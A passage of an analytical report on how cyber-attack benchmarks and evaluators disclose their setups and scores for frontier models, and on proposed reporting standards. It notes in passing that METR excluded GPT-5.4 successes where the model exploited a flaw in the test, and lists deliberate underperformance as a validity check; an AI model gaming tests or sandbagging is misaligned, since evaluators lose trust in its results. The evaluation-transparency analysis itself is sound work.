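The two publications also differ on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits for using its models but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. Anthropic's account may describe later runs for the leaderboard. If it describes the runs in the paper, a developer tested its own models in a study presented as independent, though the authors' verification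 would remove much of the worry.

### ExploitGym's published setup

Wang and colleagues ran each model in the harness its developer recommends and reported the version numbers, such as Claude Code 2.1.119 and Codex CLI 0.120.0. They ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, in Claude Code. They also listed the checkpoint and reasoning effort for nearly every model. Each run had two hours, four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and could reach the internet only to install software from a short list of approved sources.

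Wang and colleagues also describe the safeguards in place during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off their filters under access programmes for security researchers, but the models kept their refusal training. The paper reports 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1 out of 898 tasks, few enough for readers to rule out refusals as the main reason for low scores.

Disclosure is thinnest for Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available at the time. Wang and colleagues leave its checkpoint and cost blank. They note that it received extra instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which they don't print, while every other model got only the common prompt. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless write that all models ran "with identical prompts", which is true only of the common prompt. Mythos Preview had the highest score, and nobody has published how much the extra instructions helped.

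The judging also differed between models. Two AI judges, one based on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether each exploit used the intended flaw, and people settled disagreements. For the models that Anthropic ran, only the Claude judge did this. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 runs, the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes and the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to affect the ranking.

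A more important setting is whether the targets have their standard defences on. The main results come from runs with these defences off. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with the defences on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21. Anthropic's system cards do not report this setting.

Wang and colleagues write that they switched off the safeguards to measure the "capability boundary" of the models. That is a claim about the models' best performance, but the rest of the setup was modest. Each model got one attempt per task and no specialist tools for finding or exploiting flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task, often stopping because it decided that a flaw could not be exploited. It solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. A harness that told it to continue might have raised its score, although Lee and Brumley's nudges made little difference to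 the same model on ExploitBench.

Wang and colleagues list most of these limits themselves. They also describe each attempt as "cost-gated" but don't state a spending limit. The term may refer only to the cost of running more attempts.

### Why ExploitGym has 898 tasks or 869

Wang and colleagues describe 898 tasks, covering 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The system cards' figure of 869 probably comes from the public release. The Substack writer kenhuangus says version 1.0 contains 869 of the 898 tasks, which fits the "v1" in OpenAI's card.

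The 29 missing tasks make little difference to a percentage if they resemble the others. GPT-5.5's 120 successes are 13.4% of the full 898 tasks, and would be 13.8% of the 869 released if none were on dropped tasks. The difference could be larger if the release dropped tasks that models tend to solve. If GPT-5.5 had solved all 29, its score on the release would be 91 out of 869, or 10.5%. Comparing the paper's results precisely with a system card's would require a list of the dropped tasks.

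### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Few benchmark papers describe their setups as fully as these two. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked eight papers that introduced benchmarks for AI agents and four that introduced older, static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. They began the study after they found two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark and couldn't decide, after an afternoon of reading, which to cite.

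They scored each paper on five fields, giving 0 for absent, 0.5 for partly disclosed and 1 for disclosed. A paper's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What a paper should state | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, set of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Harness version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | Does not apply |
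| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, number of attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost reporting | Tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper got full marks for its harness, mainly because none identified its software environment exactly. Testers usually package the environment as a container image, a file that holds the operating system and all the programs. Several papers named their image by a tag such as "latest", which its owner can later attach to a different image. None of the eight gave the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents that changes if anything in the image does.

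The harness field raises the average score of agent papers, contrary to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that it is partly why those papers score lower. In their figures, the field averages 0.44, above the overall 0.38, and without it the agent papers would average 0.36.

The cost field better explains the gap between the groups, but its scoring looks inconsistent. The MBPP paper, one of the four static ones, got full marks for reporting its training compute. The SWE-bench paper, which covers an agent benchmark, also reported training time but scored 0 because it did not report the cost of running the test. If all four static papers had scored 0 on cost, their average would have been 0.53, and the gap would have been about 0.16 instead of 0.28.

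The audit also covers only twelve papers, none of them about cybersecurity. One person scored them in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second scorer would change a few scores. For two of the papers, the scorer could use only the abstract and the public code repository. The scores measure only disclosure, so a careful experiment with a poor write-up gets a low score.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym on the same fields

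Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not score ExploitBench or ExploitGym. The scores below are the author's own, using their rules.

| Field | ExploitBench (2026) | ExploitGym (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 1: 41 flaws, labelled release, published grader | 0.5: 898 tasks, no version number |
| Harness specification | 0.5: full prompt and tools, but no digest for the finished images | 0.5: harness versions and time limit, but no printed prompt or digest |
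| Inference settings | 0.5: three attempts, no sampling method or date | 0.5: one attempt and most checkpoints, no sampling method or date |
| Cost reporting | 1: dollars and time for every model | 1: time for every model, dollars for all but one |
| Failure breakdown | 0.5: how far each model got, but not why it stopped | 0.5: some refusals and timeouts, no complete count |
| Overall | 0.70 | 0.60 |

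The harness score for ExploitBench is the most debatable. Lee and Brumley fix the base operating system by its digest and install other software from a dated archive, so anyone who rebuilds an image should get nearly the same thing. However, they refer to the finished images by tag, which counts as partial disclosure under the audit's rules. A more generous scorer would give 1, raising the overall score to 0.80. Lee and Brumley report that ExploitGym's images download current software at build time, so a later copy may differ from the one in the paper. They are describing a competing benchmark, but their claim is easy to check.

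Both papers score well above the agent average of 0.38, with the largest difference on cost, where all eight agent papers got 0. Two papers are too few to show that cyber benchmarks disclose more than others. Both are also newer than most of the audited papers, and the cost of running agents has become harder to ignore.

The audit's fields leave out several settings that affect hacking results, including safeguards, internet access and elicitation effort. ExploitGym would do better if the audit included them, because Wang and colleagues state that the filters were off, count refusals and describe the network restrictions. Lee and Brumley tested the public models through their ordinary interfaces and searched the transcripts for refusals. They don't report how many they found, so some of the low scores in their paper may reflect refusals to write an exploit.

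## One model described by several publishers

A reader who wants a full picture of one model has to combine documents from several publishers. Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of whether this is possible because many organisations reported on it within three months. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access because of its hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) counts about 40 organisations with access, including the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing widely used software. Almost everyone else had to judge the model from published results.

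According to Axios, Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, so if it was as capable, defenders had almost no head start.

### Anthropic's card and its unnamed testers

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, like the later Opus 5 card, reports results for the final snapshot with safeguards on unless it states otherwise. Anthropic ran only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits, and the model solved each of them in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one attempt each. Anthropic switched off the model's separate reasoning phase and gave it a "think" tool for reasoning between steps. The card does not name the harness or give a token or turn limit.

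Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview the Firefox test that it later used on Mythos 5.1. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber section, gives the values from both charts. The total success rate, which includes partial control of the program, barely changed, from 84.0% to 85.2%, but full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Without the second test, readers could not have known how much of the first score depended on the two flaws.

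At the end of the section, Anthropic summarises tests by outsiders whom it does not name. They tested "an early snapshot", which was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed on a range that simulates industrial equipment. AISI's April post describes the same pattern. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, but got stuck on the industrial range, Cooling Tower.

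The unnamed testers were therefore almost certainly AISI, but the match is easy to miss. Anthropic estimates that the corporate attack takes an expert over 10 hours, while AISI estimates 20 hours for The Last Ones, so a reader could reasonably think these were two different ranges. AISI's post says only "Mythos Preview", without mentioning a checkpoint. In April, a reader could learn that AISI's scores came from an early version only by finding two words in Anthropic's card and working out whose tests they described.

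### 73% or 68.6%

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. Its evaluation of GPT-5.5, published on 30 April, gives Mythos Preview a lower score on expert tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both report 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

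Neither article mentions the earlier 73% or a reason for the change. AISI doesn't explain the change in its April post or in its May post on the pace of cyber progress.

AISI's published expert scores, including the pass@5 figures that OpenAI printed in GPT-5.5's system card, are all consistent with a set of 21 tasks. If the set has 21 tasks, five runs per task makes 105 runs per model. A score of 68.6% is then 72 successes and 73% is 77, a difference of five runs.

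Five runs is also the number AISI gave each task. AISI may have corrected the scoring of one task, replaced a task, removed successes after reviewing transcripts, or rerun the model. A different checkpoint is a less likely explanation, because the newer checkpoint AISI later tested did better on the ranges.

AISI's pass@1 for GPT-5.5 also differs between publishers, at 66.7% (70 successes) in OpenAI's card and 71.4% (75 successes) in AISI's own report. Combining AISI's April post with OpenAI's card puts Mythos Preview ahead by seven successful runs, while AISI's report alone puts GPT-5.5 ahead by three. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance.

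AISI could have prevented this with a short note next to the 68.6%. Under its Cybench chart, for example, Anthropic warns that the figures may not match earlier ones because it had wrongly marked some successful submissions as failures.

### Two checkpoints and two opinions

Many people already expected GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview to perform similarly when AISI published its GPT-5.5 report. On 23 April, XBOW (2026), which sells automated security testing, had written that GPT-5.5 seemed "rather comparable" to Mythos "by all accounts". AISI's report appeared to confirm this. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten.

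Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder went further and suggested that Anthropic might not have needed such tight restrictions. On 13 May, Schneier on Security wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the two models were comparable and that anyone could use OpenAI's.

In the same month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The blog post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* discusses these results and finds a substantial gap between the early and final versions of Mythos Preview, and another between GPT-5.5 and Mythos.

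The two groups were largely describing different models under one name. Epoch AI calls them the "early" and "April" versions and says Project Glasswing received the April version on 7 April. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* also reports that partners got the newer checkpoint. AISI calls it only "newer" and gives no date. The score that most people quoted in April and early May was therefore for a version that Anthropic's partners were not using.

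The checkpoint does not explain why AISI's May post reports three completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 instead of two. The Decoder describes a line on AISI's chart as "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which might be a version with fewer restrictions, but AISI's text refers only to "GPT-5.5". The extra completion could come from a different variant or from a new set of runs.

Another two results seem to conflict. In the May post, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. Yet it had failed more than a quarter of its expert-level runs with 20 times as many. This is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. The time estimates might also come from the newer checkpoint, but AISI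 specifies the checkpoint only for the ranges.

### The same model on benchmark sites

Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to full code execution in the plain harness and 16 with automatic nudges. Cheng and colleagues report 21 because they count a flaw if the model succeeded in either condition. The Decoder's article on the leaderboard attributes all 21 to the nudged condition, which would make nudging look helpful, although Lee and Brumley found slightly fewer full exploits with it.

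The average score also varies. The leaderboard lists Mythos Preview at 9.55 of 16 signs of progress without nudges and 9.90 with them. CAISI reports 57.2%, or about 9.15 of 16, and its adapted harness may account for the difference.

The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym depends on what counts as a success. The table uses the results Wang and colleagues published for 898 tasks.

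| What counts as a success | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution by any route | 226 | 210 |
| Code execution through the intended flaw | 157 | 120 |
| The same, on Linux kernel tasks only | 12 | 22 |
| Solved tasks of all kinds, rerun with standard defences on | 45 | 21 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% in the first row and 31% in the second, and more than doubles its result in the last, but it trails on the kernel. Each row is a reasonable measure, so the paper can support both "GPT-5.5 nearly matches Mythos" and "Mythos is far ahead." Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after the two-hour limit, so the limit understates its skill, but the researchers did not give GPT-5.5 the same longer test.

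### XBOW's test

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes XBOW's own tests of Mythos Preview. XBOW's agents had up to 80 actions, such as a shell command or a Python script, to find a vulnerability in a web application and prove that it worked. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both had the source code. Ziegler reports results from XBOW's own harness separately from those in Claude Code because he thinks the harness materially affects the outcome.

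Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 looks larger in odds than in success rates. Ziegler prefers odds, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate. The Decoder reads his chart as showing odds of nearly 11 for Mythos Preview and roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5. Odds of *o* correspond to a success rate of *o* / (1 + *o*), so these are about 92% and 88%. Odds are a sensible choice near 100%, where a few points can mean many fewer misses, but a reader who skips the axis label may think the success rates are much further apart.

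Ziegler concludes that Mythos Preview was not the best in its class once XBOW adjusted for running costs, and that giving GPT-5.5 more time is often the better choice. In June, XBOW (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the best "discovery efficiency" of any model it had tested. That is consistent with Ziegler's findings, but XBOW was also announcing that its customers could now use GPT-5.5.

Ziegler does not state which checkpoint XBOW tested. Anthropic invited the company about two months before his 12 May article, so the checkpoint may well have been a pre-release version. The table compares what the main documents disclose about the model and its setup.

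| Publication | Version tested | Harness and tools | Limits and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card | Final snapshot for its own tests, early snapshot for outside tests | "Think" tool; no harness named | Attempts stated, no token or turn limits |
| AISI, April | Absent | Absent | Both stated |
| AISI, May | "Newer" checkpoint for the ranges, no date | "Simple" harness for short tasks; no tool list | Tokens stated; attempts stated for ranges |
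| Lee and Brumley | Absent | Full prompt and six tools | 300 turns, three attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | Absent | Claude Code, plus unpublished instructions | Two hours, one attempt |
| Ziegler | Absent | XBOW's agents; Claude Code kept separate | 80 actions, no number of attempts |

The column for the version tested is the emptiest, and it is the one that caused most of the confusion.

### Epoch AI's combined index

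Epoch AI built its combined index in June to settle this argument. It adapted its existing method for putting scores from different tests on a common scale, plotted the models by date and compared each with the linear trend since early 2025. It put the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which supports the view that the checkpoint caused much of the disagreement.

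Epoch AI discloses that it had to read several sets of results off charts. These were AISI's capture-the-flag scores, the newer models' results on The Last Ones, XBOW's odds, and most scores on SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Misreading a chart by a point or two would hardly matter given an interval ten months wide.

Other inputs came from private correspondence. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws allow code execution, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. This raises Mythos Preview from 17.5% (157 of 898) to about 27% (157 of roughly 584). Any ceiling of 50% or more gives similar index results. Irregular also confirmed privately that different companies' CyScenarioBench scores were comparable, which readers could not check from the system cards.

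Epoch AI had to leave out the newer checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower because the index uses the average number of steps, which AISI did not publish. Epoch AI converted XBOW's odds back into success rates but could not confirm any further details of the test with the company.

The SCONE-bench score may be a more serious problem. Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview 100%, citing Cheng and colleagues' remark that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. But that remark was about an updated version with 12 recent contracts. If the other models' scores come from the original 405, Epoch AI compared 12 out of 12 with results on a different and much larger set. It lists SCONE-bench among the four benchmarks that contribute most to Mythos Preview's lead, so correcting the error, if it is one, could shorten the 7-month lead. The lead would probably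 not disappear, because the model also did well on the other three benchmarks, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges.

Epoch AI limits its conclusion to exploit development, the skill that most of these benchmarks measure. It is less sure that Mythos Preview is much better at finding vulnerabilities, the subject of the Schneier on Security headline. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos Preview.

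### What one more line would have settled

Several of these disagreements needed only a sentence from the publisher.

| Disagreement | Line that would have settled it |
|---|---|
| Whether commentators were comparing GPT-5.5 with the released Mythos Preview | A statement in AISI's April post that it had tested an early snapshot |
| 73% or 68.6% on expert tasks | A note on what AISI changed between the two reports |
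| Two or three completions for GPT-5.5 | The variant's name, and whether AISI ran it again |
| One corporate range or two | The name of the range in Anthropic's card |
| SCONE-bench scores in the index | The number of contracts behind each model's score |

The first line was the most valuable, but AISI may not have been allowed to publish it, because developers often control what testers can reveal about unreleased versions. However, Anthropic disclosed the early snapshot in its own card, so secrecy seems an unlikely reason for the omission.

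More disclosure would not show which model is better at finishing The Last Ones, because there have been too few attempts. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, one particular model would get six or more nearly one time in five. The newer checkpoint's lead of six to three over GPT-5.5 could therefore be luck, and the earlier score of three to two is almost no evidence of a difference. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI has put a 100-million-token run at about $85 for recent Opus models, and Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much per token. Forty runs of Mythos Preview would cost around $17,000, which a government institute could probably afford.

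An extra line also would not settle whether Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities. That would require giving it and an older model the same code, harness and budget, and counting the real flaws each finds. People would also still disagree about value for money, since a bank protecting its payment system and a volunteer maintaining a small library could reasonably choose different models from the same complete data.

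## Proposed checklists and legal reporting duties

Publishers could have prevented most of the confusion over Mythos Preview by adding a few sentences. Since 2025, several groups have drafted lists of what an evaluation report should contain. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some reporting from the largest developers. The best lists would give outside readers more detail about an evaluation's setup than the laws do, because the laws mostly require developers to publish summaries.

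### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most exact of these lists, a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities in a system card. The researchers revised it after feedback from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat each test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's performance, the results, a baseline for comparison and the interpretation.

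A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each criterion where it meets only a stated minimum. Three criteria cover elicitation.

| Criterion | Minimum, for half a point | Needed for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of the capability gap to the released model |
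| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling, tools and harness, in brief | The same in detail, with the process for designing prompts, the limits on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature |

Mythos Preview's readers most needed the estimate of the capability gap, because AISI's April scores were for an early snapshot. McCaslin and colleagues would accept a rough estimate, such as both versions' scores on one unsaturated benchmark, or even a short description in words.

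They also invented example reports that would earn full marks. In one, a developer reports that six researchers worked on elicitation full time for eight weeks and that red-team specialists added 120 hours. It says its team first tried a subset of the questions, read the transcripts for spurious failures and then tested different prompts, harnesses and tools. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives figures like these in the three system cards compared above.

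Under STREAM, only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details in a benchmark's original paper. This is strict, but it would discourage AISI's habit of referring readers to an older paper for the details of its ranges. As an exception, developers only have to name open-source harnesses. For cyber tests, this is probably too lenient without a version number, because default settings change between versions.

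STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote that extending it to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward", but no cyber version seems to have appeared.

The three elicitation criteria could apply to hacking tests almost unchanged, but the scoring would need more work. Six of the 28 criteria concern human or AI graders, which a capture-the-flag task doesn't need because the scorer only checks the flag. Two more apply only to tests without a human baseline. Removing these eight leaves 20. If those counted equally, a developer could leave out the harness, tools, model version and token budget and still score up to 18. A cyber version should probably split the criterion on elicitation methods into several, and add criteria for internet access and the target's defences.

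### STREAM applied to three company reports

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, tested it on three company reports published before the standard existed: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They published the results in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most of the benchmarks, two analysts scored separately and all three then settled the disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

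Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and eight were met in full. (The total is 23 here, apparently because the researchers counted alternative criteria, such as those for human and AI graders, only once.) No company came close to 16 on any single benchmark. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any benchmark, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another's reporting practices.

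None of the reports gave full details of elicitation. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld them for fear of helping attackers or giving away something commercially valuable. The reports also didn't state what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, an omission that is harder to explain by a need for secrecy.

The study also gives a good example of a test setting that hid progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, later ran the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

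Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so their results probably make the industry of early 2025 look more transparent than it was. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. For cyber tests, the improvement is uneven. By STREAM's rules, the ExploitBench result in Anthropic's Opus 5 card would earn about two of the three elicitation points, losing half a point for not counting refusals and half for incomplete detail on tools and prompts. OpenAI's ExploitBench result for Astra would earn half a point at most, because the card doesn't state which variant was tested.

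### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* applies more directly to cybersecurity than STREAM does, because it covers agents that use tools over many steps. The evidence OpenAI wants depends on whether a score is meant to show a model's best performance or to compare models under equal conditions. The playbook also proposes six items for future reporting standards, and the table pairs each with a gap in the cyber record that it would have filled.

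| Item | What the report should state | Gap it would have filled |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems or estimates the limit of a capability | Wang and colleagues' claim about a "capability boundary", based on one attempt per task |
| Evaluation content | Enough about the tasks to show which skills they test | Whether ExploitGym's targets had their defences on in Anthropic's tests |
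| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Which variant of Astra took the cyber benchmarks |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost and, where it applies, expected cost per success | How many attempts Astra had at each FrontierCyber challenge |
| Elicitation methods | Choices of harness, and how closely the test matches the claim | Whether Irregular's Astra scores are the best of several harnesses |
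| Validity checks | How the testers looked for cheating, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases changed the score | How many successes AISI removed after reading transcripts |

To illustrate validity checks, OpenAI cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete, measured in human working time. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. OpenAI wants evaluators to report which successes they excluded, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

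OpenAI also wants evaluators to say when their setup changes between tests. It praises METR for re-evaluating models when switching to new testing software, which kept the scores comparable. OpenAI's own record on this is worse than METR's, for example with its rebuilt capture-the-flag test.

If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants the report to describe it as performance under that harness and budget, not as a ceiling. OpenAI regards avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure.

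OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own harness, and also suggests using Codex to compare coding agents from different developers. The baseline makes sense because attackers can use Codex. But a developer's models may do especially well in its own harness, so a ranking made only in Codex could favour OpenAI.

The six items apply "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI does not ask evaluators to say when they use this exception. STREAM is stricter. A developer that omits sensitive details keeps its marks only if it confirms that an independent party has seen them, and that party vouches for the relevant point.

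About three months after the playbook appeared, Irregular's report on Astra left out the harness, the tool list and the budget without giving a reason. Readers therefore can't tell whether Irregular followed OpenAI's recommendations, which allow omissions for confidentiality, or ignored most of them.

### Audit Cards, EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Three further proposals have confusingly similar names. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on the evaluators. An audit card covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It should also list the changes, such as substantial further training, that would make the findings obsolete. With such a list beside AISI's April scores, readers would have known not to assume that the scores applied to later checkpoints of Mythos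 Preview.

The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each feature. The average was 1.15 for the method but 0.35 for access and resources. Seven reports gave minimal information about access and resources, and the other 13 gave none. This feature covers safeguards, computing power and time, so it overlaps most with what a reader of cyber results needs.

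The average for who chose and paid the evaluators was even lower, at 0.15. The same question applies to cyber results. XBOW sells a product that runs on the models it ranks, and Anthropic says it ran the Claude models for ExploitBench itself.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary of all the evaluations of one model, after reviewing 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports. Each row gives a capability, the benchmark, the metric, the score and the prompting method. They filled in cards for three models. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, it is easy to see that six of the 11 capability rows have no metric.

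An EvalCard would be much less useful for hacking tests, because its main fields have no place for a harness, a tool list or a token limit. A pass@12 score from an unknown harness would fill the row and look well documented. The EvalCard does have a section for outside assessments, which should name the evaluator and link to the assessment of the version tested. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview neither named the evaluator nor linked to an assessment for the tests that AISI almost certainly ran.

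Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so their software collects published results automatically and shows readers what is missing. For every result, it checks whether the publisher gave the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, it also checks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits.

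In a check of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, at least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For agents, the plan and the limits were always missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers disclosed none.

These figures probably overstate how much publishers leave out, because the software draws on leaderboards and databases, which can omit settings that the papers report. Lee and Brumley clearly state ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns, for example, but a leaderboard that lists only names and scores would omit it. The figures are a better guide to what someone who relies on collected scores will find, which may be what matters for most readers. Temperature is also an odd choice for a short list of essentials,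 since it barely affected one of the two models tested in the international testing exercise.

None of these cards would readily expose runs that a publisher made and didn't report. Preregistration comes closest to doing so, because evaluators publish their plan before testing and readers can compare it with the results. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues covered.

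### Guidance from NIST and the International Network

NIST published a draft of its voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It does not appear to have published a final version yet. The guidance applies to language models and agents, and its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI, which wrote it, expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

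Some of the comments are relevant to cyber scores. Researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. A pass@12 score on a hacking test gives little information about reliability. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that evaluation results increasingly affect certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asked NIST to consider non-technical readers.

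The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft. Its most useful advice is to record the history of a test, including each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and dropped, and label their logs so that trial runs can't be mistaken for final ones. Of these documents, this one comes closest to addressing unreported runs, though it emphasizes keeping records more than publishing them.

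The Network also suggests that evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune the setup on 70–80% of the task set and keep 20–30% for the final score, so that they don't tune on the tasks they report. This works poorly for small cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so the final score would cover about 8 to 12 of them, and one extra exploit would move it by roughly ten points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. Testers with a small benchmark would probably do better to tune the harness on a different one and report results on all of the small one's tasks.

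The Network's list also includes the company that hosts the model, because hosts may run compressed versions of it that perform differently. The Network excludes tests of agents from its scope, though it says many of its practices still apply to them, and it refers evaluators to NIST's draft and other work for harness design. Because most hacking tests are tests of agents, the Network gives the least guidance on the area where cyber results vary most.

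ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, lists a shorter set of minimum disclosures for evaluators of any kind: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model's score of 87 is weak evidence that it is better.

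### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals on the eight fields used for the invented Model M. NIST's draft has no column of its own, but the International Network's document follows it closely.

| Field | STREAM | OpenAI's playbook | Audit Cards | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Required | Required | General description of method | No field | Required for agents | Agents out of scope; code version recorded |
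| Tool list | Required | Required | General description of method | No field | Not among the essentials | Agents out of scope |
| Internet access | Only as a tool | Only as a tool or a source of contamination | No field | No field | Not among the essentials | Advises switching it off unless essential |
| Budget and attempts | Limits and number of runs | Required, with cost per success | Evaluators' own time, money and computing power | No field | Token maximum; limits for agents | Number of attempts and reasoning effort |
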